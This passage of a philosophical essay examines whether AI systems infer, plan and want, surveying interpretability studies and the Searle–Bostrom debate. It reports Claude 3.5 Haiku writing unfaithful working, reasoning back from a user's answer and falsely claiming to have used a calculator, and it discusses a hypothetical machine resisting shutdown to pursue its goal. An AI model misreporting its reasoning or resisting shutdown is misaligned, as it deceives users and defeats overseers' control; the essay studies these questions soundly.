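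Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models to compare two things, then asked again with the two reversed. Some models answered yes both times and wrote plausible reasoning for each answer. The rate of such unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned in writing first. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, so their figures do not contradict these results or mean that most of a model's written reasoning is false.

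Lindsey and colleagues could compare the steps Haiku wrote out with the computation inside the model. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, it found the square root of 64, as its written steps said. A second problem required it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it could not calculate that cosine. Told that the user had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4, Haiku divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's written steps changed to match.

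Haiku's working was unfaithful in this case, but the model still derived 0.8 from 4 and 5. Suppressing the features for either number moved it away from that result. A person who looks for arguments to support a conclusion she has already reached is also reasoning, although not in the order she presents. When the user gave no answer to work back from, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. So a model that gives unfaithful working can have reasoned in a different way or merely guessed.

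Hints like the professor's remark are also easy to use without writing anything down. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a similar experiment with clues that a model could use only after a complicated calculation. The written working then almost always revealed the clue. In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the internal patterns harmed Sonnet 4.5's answers to school maths problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. They think the written steps held results that the model would otherwise have had to hold internally.

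Millière and Buckner add that writing out steps lets models solve some problems they cannot solve in a single pass through the network, because each step depends on the one before. But they also cite experiments in which models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps than after training on valid ones. In those experiments, the written steps may have helped the models without being an argument for their answers.

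A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may be invented, so it cannot establish whether the model derived that answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested models' self-reports by planting known concepts in their activations and asking whether they noticed anything. In some circumstances, the models noticed and named the right concept, so their reports about themselves are not always invented.

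### Puzzles and proofs

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple questioned how well models that write out their working can reason. They tested such models on four puzzles that could be made longer or shorter. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

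On puzzles of medium difficulty, these models did better than models that answered straight away. Beyond a certain length, all of them failed completely. As the puzzles approached that length, the models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could usually solve the five-disc tower but failed a river-crossing puzzle of only 11 moves, perhaps because it had seen fewer examples of that puzzle in training.

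Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that some of the longer river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving them. He also argued that a full list of moves for the tallest towers would not fit within the models' output limits. When he asked models for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, they could generally write one.

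The output limits do not explain every failure, because the models also failed on towers whose solutions would have fitted within them. Many people would also lose their place in a thousand moves, and we would not conclude that they cannot reason. The models' failure to improve when given a ready-made procedure is harder to defend, since a very simple program could follow it without a mistake. But a model that gets through 31 moves, each of which depends on where the last one left the discs, has done more than recognise the puzzle. Unfamiliar puzzles matter because the model may have memorised that solution.

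The models in these tests are now more than a year old. Millière and Buckner report that the best models increasingly solve competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs, but can still get wrong variations of trick questions such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

If a competition problem is new, the model cannot have recalled its whole proof. But a valid proof does not show how the model found it. The model may have tried thousands of approaches and kept the one that worked, which would also count as deriving the proof if each attempt depended on the results of earlier ones.

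### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Some philosophers think that one state can lead to another without any inference taking place. Paul Boghossian gives the example of a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he does not infer the second from the first. In *What Is Inference?* (2014), Boghossian proposed the "taking condition", which says that a thinker infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it for that reason. Unlike Stoljar and Zhang's argument from rationality, this condition applies to each single inference, and someone can meet it while reasoning badly. Swapping Texas for California shows that Haiku's answer depended on Texas, but not that Haiku took any premise to support its answer.

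There are reasons to think that the condition requires a conscious subject, although it does not mention experience. It is the thinker who takes premises to support a conclusion, not a part of her brain. When a chess player concludes that her queen is lost, she seems to see that this follows from the position. If such seeing is a conscious experience, a machine without experience cannot have it. On a less demanding reading, she takes the premises to support the conclusion if she would defend it by citing them and would give it up if they turned out to be false. A language model can often do both within a conversation, and this reading does not require it to feel anything.

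Boghossian's condition also faces a regress, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895 in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Suppose a woman believes that it rained, and that if it rained, the ground is wet. To infer that the ground is wet, she must take these two beliefs to support that conclusion. If she does so by forming a third belief, that belief looks like another premise, and she must take all three to support the conclusion. That requires a fourth belief, and so on, so she never reaches the conclusion.

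At some point, then, a reasoner must move from premises to conclusion without a further belief that the move is correct. Boghossian recognises this problem and suggests that taking the premises to support the conclusion might consist in following a rule of inference, and that following a rule may be too basic to analyse. This stops the regress, but it makes it harder to say what is missing from a machine that reliably moves from the same premises to the same conclusions. Someone could answer that people make the final move because they consciously grasp that it is right, but would then have to explain how that grasp leads to the conclusion without becoming another premise.

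Other accounts leave out the taking condition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require only a built-in logical rule that works on sentence-like states. As Millière and Buckner explain, Nicholas Shea distinguishes procedures that depend on particular contents from those that work the same way whatever the content. The rule "if A then B; A; so B" is of the second kind, since it works the same way for statements about rain and statements about chess. Buckner's account is meant to include animals without language, so it allows inferences that use mental maps or similarities between cases.

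There is some evidence that neural networks can learn procedures of Shea's general kind. In an experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, Wu and colleagues trained a network on short programs in which variables get their values from other variables, as in "a = 5, b = a, c = b". The network used shallow shortcuts at first but eventually followed the chain whatever the names and values were. The evidence is less clear for models trained on ordinary text. Kim and colleagues found a general mechanism for syllogisms, but a model's knowledge of the world can override it when the two conflict. People are similarly more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion.

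The Dallas example is a mixed case by Shea's standard. The link from Texas to Austin is specific to its content, and Gottlieb and colleagues could fairly call it an association. The way the first step's result passes to the second is more general, because replacing Texas with California produces the correct capital, Sacramento. The network that learned to trace variables is a clearer case of inference in Shea's sense, though it was trained only for that task.

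## Whether machines anticipate outcomes

A system can work out a sum without looking ahead. Saying that the chess program "saw that it would lose its queen" credits it with more than working out a sum, because the loss has not happened and won't happen if the program plays well. People use "anticipate" for at least four different things, and a machine could do some of them without the others.

### Four things called anticipation

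Many trees shed their leaves when the days get shorter, before the frost arrives, because natural selection has adjusted them to what usually comes next. Removing the usual outcome tests whether a behavior is merely this kind of adjustment. If a tree in a heated greenhouse still sheds its leaves every autumn, nothing in the tree registers that the cold has failed to come.

Prediction requires a forecast that events can show to be wrong. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token before the actual token arrives, and its developers measure how far off those probabilities were. A system predicts if it has a state that represents the coming input in advance, even if it does not act on the forecast. A weather program, for example, can predict rain without doing anything to prepare for it.

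A system chooses by consequences if it predicts what would follow from each available action and acts on the comparison. Researchers can test for this by changing what the system predicts would follow from one action and seeing whether its choice changes. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, they made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets. They then returned the rats to the lever, which no longer released pellets. The rats that had been made ill pressed less than the others, although pressing had never made them ill. They seem to have combined their knowledge of what the lever produced with what they had since learned about the pellets. Rats trained for much longer kept pressing even after the pellets had made them ill, which suggests that the action had become a habit.

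Finally, a person can imagine herself in a future situation. The night before a tournament, a chess player may picture herself losing, shaking her opponent's hand and having to tell her friends. One test is to ask her to describe the scene. With animals and young children, psychologists instead look for signs that the subject is preparing for a need it does not yet have.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave the best-known general definition of anticipation in *Anticipatory Systems* (1985). An anticipatory system contains a predictive model of itself or its environment, and changes its present state according to what the model predicts about a later time. The model and its prediction exist now, so a future event can seem to affect the present without backward causation. The definition doesn't mention experience. How much it covers depends on what counts as a model, and Rosen said that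 a tree has one, which links short days to cold. That seems too broad if a model must contain representations, because it is doubtful that anything in the tree represents the cold.

Daniel Dennett drew finer distinctions in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), describing four kinds of creature. A Darwinian creature has fixed responses and dies if they are bad. A Skinnerian creature tries actions and repeats those that bring rewards, but its first mistake may kill it. A Popperian creature tries actions in an inner model first, so that, as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, its hypotheses can die in its place. A Gregorian creature also borrows tools for thinking from its culture, above all words. The tree is a Darwinian creature, and the chess program is a Popperian one, though only within chess. A language agent that writes out several plans and rejects all but one seems to be trying out actions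 in words.

### A move chosen because of a position that never occurs

Suppose a chess program can either take a pawn with its queen or retreat the queen, and it looks at two replies to each move. It scores the resulting positions in pawns, counting a queen as nine, and positive scores favour the program.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | Bishop takes queen | −8 |
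| Queen takes pawn | Knight retreats | +1 |
| Queen retreats | Opponent castles | 0 |
| Queen retreats | Opponent exposes his king | +2 |

The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for it, so each move is worth the lower of its two scores:

value(take pawn) = min(−8, +1) = −8

value(retreat) = min(0, +2) = 0

The chess program retreats because that move has the higher value. A program that did not evaluate the opponent's replies would have counted the extra pawn and taken it. This program would also take the pawn if the bishop could not reach the queen, because the value of taking it would then be +1. Its choice therefore depends on the score of a position that never appears on the board.

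The program considered that position in the sense that it set the position up in memory, scored it, compared the result with others and then took the moves back. An engineer could say exactly when it did so, and could also name positions that it did not consider. If the program had examined the retreat first and scored it 0, it could have stopped examining the capture as soon as it found the −8, without examining the knight's retreat.

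This is enough to pass the test for choosing by consequences. But the program predicted that it would lose its queen if it took the pawn, so the original sentence is true only with that condition added. The predicted loss also affects the program's choice only by changing the comparison. Someone who thinks that considering a danger involves some feeling about it will say that the program merely compared numbers.

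### Look-ahead without a built-in search

Programmers wrote that search. A neural network that learns from examples might play without one, for instance by learning that certain patterns of pieces usually favour certain moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, does more than this. Leela normally combines a neural network with a tree search, but the researchers removed the search and studied only the network that proposes moves. This network takes in a position and, in a single pass through its 15 layers, gives a probability for every legal move. The original network also received earlier positions from the game. As *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains, the team retrained it to use only the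 current position, which made it easier to construct altered positions for the experiments.

The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move. They discarded puzzles that a weaker network could solve, because recognizing simple patterns might be enough to solve them, and puzzles that Leela got wrong. This left 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, its internal activity for h4 should help it choose the knight move, even though the rook doesn't move there until White's next turn.

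To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, in a way that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied Leela's activity on one square from the altered position into its processing of the original. Replacing the activity on the square where White's next piece would land, such as h4, lowered the odds of the correct move enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The most influential other square would have lowered 50% only to about 37%, excluding the square changed in the altered position and the one where the first move lands.

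Some of the network's components carry information between squares that a rook could move between, and others do the same for knights and bishops. In other interventions, the researchers stopped the relevant components from carrying information away from the future square, so the network could no longer use them to compute what a rook on h4 would attack. This greatly reduced the odds of the right move in 60% of the puzzles tested. A simple probe of the network could also identify White's next move, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

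These results show that a predicted consequence affects the network's choice, but not that the network compares several possible moves, as the program with the game tree does, because Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each puzzle. They also picked puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, so the network may choose most of its moves without looking ahead.

The network may find the right continuation but not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final move-choosing step to its earlier layers to see what it would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer would have played the right move, but the network's final choice was wrong. The earlier experiments gave similar results on these puzzles, so look-ahead was still working. Most of the puzzles required a sacrifice,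 and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers altered its activity to counteract a tendency towards safe play in the later layers, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

A human player who sees a brilliant sacrifice but plays something safer might have a good reason, such as doubting her calculation. But Leela has a separate output that estimates its chance of winning from a position, and in 97% of these puzzles, that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. So the network can represent a good outcome without choosing the move that leads to it. To show that it chooses moves by their consequences, researchers need to look at its final move as well as its internal states.

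### Plans in a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter test, under which a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The network learned by trial and error and had no built-in model of what its moves would do.

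The researchers trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the network would later step onto it and from which direction. Another probe predicted whether the network would push a box off the square, and which way. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes also changed as the network processed the level. In one case, the network began with an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. Making the network stand still for five steps before its first move gave it time to improve its plans, and the probes' predictions became more accurate.

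To test whether these plans controlled the network's behavior, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long solution. The network normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route, and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The network then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered. When the choice was between routes for a box, it pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of cases. Patterns from random probes worked in 4% to 34% of cases.

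This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and that they guide its actions. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker because it comes mainly from individual levels in which the network replaced a bad route with a better one. Still, that change would be hard to explain if the network were just repeating moves that had worked before. In Dennett's terms, it has learned to be a Popperian creature, at least within Sokoban.

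### Choosing a rhyme before the line

The best-known evidence about language models comes from the 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California. They also asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

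When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". It also changed the words before the rhyme, dropping "like a", which leads naturally to an animal but not to a habit. In 25 other poems, the researchers added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. After a line about moonlight, for example, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

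According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the result contradicted the view that language models are sophisticated autocomplete that only predicts the next word. The result does show that predicting the next word can involve preparing for a later one. A network that learned from rhyming poems would predict the middle of a line better if it had some idea of how the line would end.

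Anthropic's experiment meets two of Bush and colleagues' three conditions, because the model represents a later word and that word shapes the line. It does not show that the model predicted how a line ending in "rabbit" would turn out and preferred it to one ending in "habit". It is also hard to say whether the "rabbit" state is more like an expectation or an intention, because the model itself writes the word it predicts.

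### How common latent planning is

Anthropic's evidence came from a few examples in one model that outsiders cannot inspect. In *What's the Plan?* (January 2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues reported a simpler test of 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged a model's activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with "sick", and did the same for "pain". They subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average, multiplied the result by 1.5, and added it to the model's activations at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly.

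The change also affected the words before the rhyme. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one model normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In another test, the researchers removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Its answer fitted the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rhyme had influenced the words leading up to it.

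They found something similar when models answered questions. The noun "eye" needs "an" before it, while "heart" needs "a". Steering a model towards the other noun at the end of the question changed which article it wrote before the noun. This happened in all 23 models, but choosing the right article requires looking only one word ahead.

In most of the models in the rhyme experiments, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line, which is the word the second line must rhyme with. The intervention may therefore have changed the sound the model had to match, without altering any plan. Steering at the line break, as in Anthropic's experiment, had a pronounced effect only in Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

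In May 2026, Ma and Rui examined this difference in *Where's the Plan?*, testing models from three families, the largest with 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But when they replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme, in up to 63% of cases, a rough estimate based on five pairs of prompts. The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. Ma and Rui suggest that information about the rhyme may collect at the line break because the model attends to the word before it, even if the model doesn't later use the information from that position.

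A person writing the second line of a couplet can likewise choose its last word at the start, or keep the sound in mind and find a word when she gets there. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) call these planning and improvising. They count a model as planning if it has a feature that represents a particular later word, and if suppressing that feature early changes the next word and at least one word between it and the later word, and removes the later word from the output. They count it as improvising if the feature affects the output only immediately before the later word.

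By this standard, the small model Gemma-2-2B did not plan when given the line about the carrot. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" had no effect until the last word. This need not contradict Maar and colleagues' results for models of a similar size. They looked for a plan to use a certain sound, while Nainani and colleagues looked for a plan to use a certain word, and a small model might plan the sound without planning the word.

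The same model did plan some of its code. In one task, it had to sort a list of school subjects by their marks, the second item in each entry. The correct program named the list, added a comma and then specified which item to sort by. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the model's features for that last part, it closed the bracket instead of adding the comma, and its program failed. Of 60 tasks that the model could solve, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the rest. A version of the model that had not been trained to follow instructions solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It still planned in many cases, though sometimes for the wrong word.

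### How far ahead plans reach

How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models and measured how much their processing of a prompt revealed about their internal states as they wrote each token of the answer. When the models continued a string according to an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. When they had to find a path between two points in a network, it lasted much longer. On short paths, the models' early processing revealed more about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if they had worked backwards from the goal.

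Some of the networks had two correct paths. After a model read the prompt, its internal states contained more information about the correct path it did not take than about a path that led nowhere. The chess experiments did not provide this kind of evidence, which matters because a system must represent more than one option to compare them. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not alter the information about the unused path, so their results do not show whether it affected the choice. They also warn that their measure does not directly test planning.

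In ordinary prose, models seem to prepare much less. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) used the activity of a model with 3 billion weights at a paragraph break to try to reconstruct the paragraph it was about to write. Their reconstructions were about as close to the actual paragraph as those of a model given only its first five tokens. They often got the general subject right but missed the details. Attempts to reconstruct an outline of a whole answer before the model began writing did worse. Another model, Gemma-2-9B, which Pochinkov and colleagues call "relatively myopic", showed little sign of its next topic until it reached the paragraph break, even though the prompt had named both topics.

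Some researchers count any information about later text that they can read from a model's activations as a sign of planning. By that definition, predicting the next topic would count even if the prediction affected nothing. Failing to find a plan is also weak evidence that there is none, because a method of reading activations may miss information that the model uses.

These figures describe what a model prepares internally before it writes anything. They do not limit how far ahead a language agent can plan, because an agent can write its plan down. The agents in Smallville, for example, write a plan for the next day and read it back in the morning, so they do not need to hold it in their activations.

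### Useful later because useful now

Much of this evidence has a rival explanation. Suppose a model reads "The chef opened the". To predict the next word, it helps to represent that the passage is about a kitchen. The same information helps with words ten places later, so a probe can use it to guess some of them. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model prepared for those words. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this the "breadcrumbs" explanation and contrasts it with "pre-caching", in which a model computes something to help with a later word even though it doesn't help with the next one.

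Ordinary training allows an error on a later word to change how a language model processes earlier ones, so it can reward preparing for later words, known as "pre-caching". One study compared this with "myopic" training, which removes that influence. If models normally do much pre-caching, those with myopic training should do noticeably worse. The results suggested that models the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, do little pre-caching. Larger models did more of it.

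*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined individual features in Gemma 2 to test whether pre-caching explains why researchers can predict later tokens from a model's activations. If it does, the features that owe most to pre-caching should be the most useful for those predictions. For predictions up to five tokens ahead, they were less useful than features that help directly with the next token. The researchers call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation.

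This is a good reason not to treat every successful probe as evidence of a plan. It counts less against the rhyme experiments, because Gemma 2's features in ordinary text may not be typical of what a model does when a line has to rhyme. The two explanations also overlap, since a plan normally helps with the next step as well as the last one. The "rabbit" features were useful immediately because they led towards "like a", and Nainani and colleagues' criteria require a planned word to affect the very next word.

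Breadcrumbs and pre-caching explain why training produced a feature, while the interventions show what the feature does now. Even if the "rabbit" features developed entirely because they helped with the next word, suppressing them would still change the end of the line. Whether a word written now depends on a later one is therefore a separate question from which explanation is right. The explanation matters more on a teleosemantic account, where content depends on function. If a feature developed only because it helped to predict the next word, it is harder to argue that its function is to represent the last word of the line.

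### Mental time travel

The psychologist Endel Tulving concluded in 1985 that remembering one's past and imagining one's future both depend on "autonoetic" consciousness, an awareness of oneself as existing through time. He had studied a man known as K.C. After a motorcycle accident, K.C. still knew many facts about his life but could not remember any event from it. When Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. said his mind was blank, and he described the same blankness when he tried to think about the day before.

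Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis developed the idea in 1997 under the name "mental time travel". On their account, people use similar abilities to relive past events and to imagine possible ones, and other animals probably cannot do either. Someone who imagines losing tomorrow's game in this way experiences something of what losing would be like. If that experience is part of mental time travel, a system without experience cannot do it. A language agent could still record that it will run out of money by Friday. This record would be about the agent's own future, but it would describe the agent much as an accountant might, without presenting Friday as something the agent will live through.

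Tulving proposed a test based on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party where the guests eat chocolate pudding, but she cannot have any because she has no spoon. The next night, she takes a spoon to bed. To pass, an animal must likewise prepare now for a need it will have later and in another place. Suddendorf and Corballis had argued that animals act only on the needs they have at the time.

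Some animals seem to anticipate needs hours ahead. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans saved suitable tools for use up to 14 hours later. The following year, Caroline Raby and colleagues reported that they had kept scrub jays in one of two rooms on different mornings and given them breakfast in only one of the rooms. When the jays could unexpectedly store food one evening, they put more of it in the room without breakfast. Critics suggest that the apes valued tools that had brought them rewards before, and that the jays had associated one room with hunger.

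Recordings from rats' brains come closer to showing how an animal looks ahead. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus are active when the rat is in particular places. Adam Johnson and David Redish found in 2007 that when a rat paused at a fork in a maze, cells for places further along one branch sometimes became active, followed by cells for the other. Corballis changed his mind in 2013, citing work on the hippocampus, and argued that rats may have a simple form of mental time travel. Suddendorf disagreed. The recordings suggest that the rat represents places it might go, but they cannot show whether it imagines itself there or experiences anything as it does so.

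Choosing by consequences does not seem to require mental time travel. The program that retreats its queen has to predict what would follow from taking the pawn, but it does not need to picture itself without a queen. K.C.'s case provides some evidence that the same is true of people. In 2012, Donna Kwan and colleagues asked him to choose between smaller sums of money at once and larger sums later. His choices were as consistent as other people's, although he could not imagine spending the money or explain why he preferred to wait. Tulving also reported that K.C. could still play chess.

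Like the people with blindsight, K.C. was conscious, so his case doesn't show that a system with no experience could weigh future outcomes. But his choices are evidence against the narrower claim that people must imagine themselves in the future to take it into account.

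## Whether fear of machine intentions depends on machine sentience

If a machine can weigh future outcomes without experiencing anything, it might also pursue an outcome that would be disastrous for people. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a machine much more intelligent than people might destroy them while pursuing its goals. Searle reviewed the book in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, published in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. He argued that there is no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us "all by themselves", because they have no motives.

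### From no motive to no danger

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes the main passages of the review. Searle's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers are not conscious, however well they perform.
2. Nothing has real motives unless it is conscious.
3. So a superintelligent computer would have no real motive to destroy us.
4. So superintelligent computers will not destroy us by themselves.

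The second premise comes from the same view of the mind as Searle's connection principle. But someone who accepts the premise can still reject the last step, which also assumes that a computer would destroy us by itself only if it had a real motive. Searle gives a reason to doubt that further assumption when he grants that a computer with no consciousness might fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess. If a program can win at chess without really wanting to win, it is not clear why it could not kill people without really wanting them dead.

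Searle says that if we are worried about a "maliciously motivated superintelligence", it matters whether the malice is real. It does matter to anyone who is afraid of being hated, but most people who worry about superintelligence are afraid that it will kill them, which it could do without real malice.

Searle's last step looks stronger if he meant that only a motive could lead a machine to do harm that nobody had told it to do. A computer with no will would then be dangerous only if people misused it. Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* reads him this way. It says that our best computers are no more likely to rise up than our best tables and chairs, and that they would not object if we rewrote their instructions to keep ourselves in charge. Searle did accept that people could build killer robots. In a passage quoted in The Hedgehog Review (2014), he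 says it is easy to imagine a conscious mind programming robots to kill every human they recognise.

A machine with no will of its own can still act against the wishes of the people who made it. Even an old chess program predicts the results of different actions and chooses between them. Comparing computers to furniture leaves out this ability, which is what makes them useful. A chess program may also bring its queen out early, though nobody told it to, because its programmers did not foresee everything that would follow from their scoring rules. Developers of language models foresee even less, since they train the models instead of writing their procedures.

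Hibbard replies that "Searle has this backwards", because the danger of AI lies in what it does. Google had put so much effort into making its self-driving cars safe because they can kill people. A machine could also do harm without wishing anyone ill. Hibbard describes one that learns to seek approval and finds that the easiest way to get it is to modify the people who give it.

### What Bostrom meant by a goal

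Bostrom had already explained that his argument did not depend on felt motives. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He argues for an "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

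He adds a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which says that many different agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, because those goals help with almost any final goal. Suppose that engineers plan to switch off the sand-counting machine tonight. It predicts that it will count a million grains in total if it lets them and a billion if it stops them. If it picks the plan with the higher count, it will try to stop them. The chess program retreated its queen because of the same kind of comparison. Fear of death plays no part in the machine's choice, and the machine may value its own survival only as a means of counting more sand.

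The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro called such intermediate goals "drives". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge that a person feels and may or may not resist through willpower. He points out that people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but we don't normally call this a drive. He also allows that a very intelligent system might pursue a goal without having anything that works like a human belief or desire.

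Bostrom could therefore accept everything Searle says about consciousness and keep his own argument. To refute it, Searle would have to show that a machine without consciousness cannot predict and compare outcomes well enough to be dangerous, and his remarks about chess and aeroplanes suggest that he did not believe this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also said in 2014 that the concern was a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not the emergence of consciousness. A high-quality decision in this sense serves the machine's objective very well, but it can be terrible for people if the objective is wrong.

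### Wanting as steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, explains the idea of intelligence behind this argument. It defines intelligence by the work it does, just as rocket engines and hamster muscles both count as engines because they turn some other kind of energy into motion, although they have little in common inside. The work of intelligence consists of prediction and steering, where steering means bringing about a particular outcome. The chess engine Stockfish steers because it keeps finding moves that lead to checkmate, whatever its human opponent tries.

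Their account of prediction does not mention experience either. Suppose that an AI has good reason to think that there is an 80% chance of a blue sky tomorrow, and its trainers want it to say so. If they reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to what actually happens, it will do better by exaggerating. Saying 100% earns 0.8 on average, while saying 80% earns (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68. If they instead use the logarithm of that probability, then an AI that says *q* has an average score of

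0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q* = 0.8. The honest forecast now scores best. As different systems get better at forecasting from the same information, their forecasts become more alike, because the same events test them all.

Steering towards an outcome has no test comparable to checking a prediction against what happens, since two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that making an AI more capable will improve its predictions but will not automatically direct it towards outcomes good for people.

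*Are you saying machines will become conscious?* calls consciousness a separate topic. Its best guess is that present systems are probably not conscious, though this becomes less certain every year. It also guesses that a superintelligence would not need to be conscious, just as a robot arm does not need blood as a human arm does. Consciousness may be an important part of how humans plan and act, but the article expects machines to do the same work in another way. If an AI spread its technology across the planet and killed everyone as a side effect, the article says, asking whether it was conscious would seem "somewhat academic".

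This definition may make it too easy to say that machines want things. A thermostat steers a room towards 20 degrees, and Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that it wants to, in their sense, since they say that people may define intelligence differently in other contexts. But wanting in this sense can be very narrow. Stockfish steers only the pieces on the board and, as they acknowledge, does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off. Their prediction about superintelligence also depends on the claim that training will produce systems whose goals extend well beyond the task they are given. Whether that claim is true depends on how training works, and a proof that machines feel nothing would not refute it.

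### Whether AI systems want anything

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected to the book in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on his blog Computational Complexity. He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, a device that reads its input and memory, follows simple instructions and produces an output. Such a machine has no wants, though its behaviour can be too complex to understand. Fortnow cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine from a program's code what its output will be like. He warns against taking our failure to understand a program as evidence that it has desires. If an AI seems to pursue a goal, that is "a property of its training", and treating it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". He worries more about people who misuse AI or trust it too much.

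Yudkowsky and Soares talk about what a system wants because it keeps reaching the same outcome despite obstacles. Fortnow is right that a program does not have desires just because it is hard to understand, but that is not their reason. A goal that comes from training can do as much harm as any other. Rice's theorem does not help Fortnow's case much, because if nobody can tell in general what a program will do, it is not very reassuring that the program only follows instructions.

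In the comments, one reader asked Fortnow whether he thought human brains do something fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, computation can produce beings that at least appear to have desires. Another reader suggested that Rice's theorem is a reason to use Dennett's intentional stance, since nobody can predict a large program's behaviour by following its instructions one at a time. That is a good reason to talk about an AI's goals, but only someone who shares Dennett's view of belief and desire will think it makes such talk literally true.

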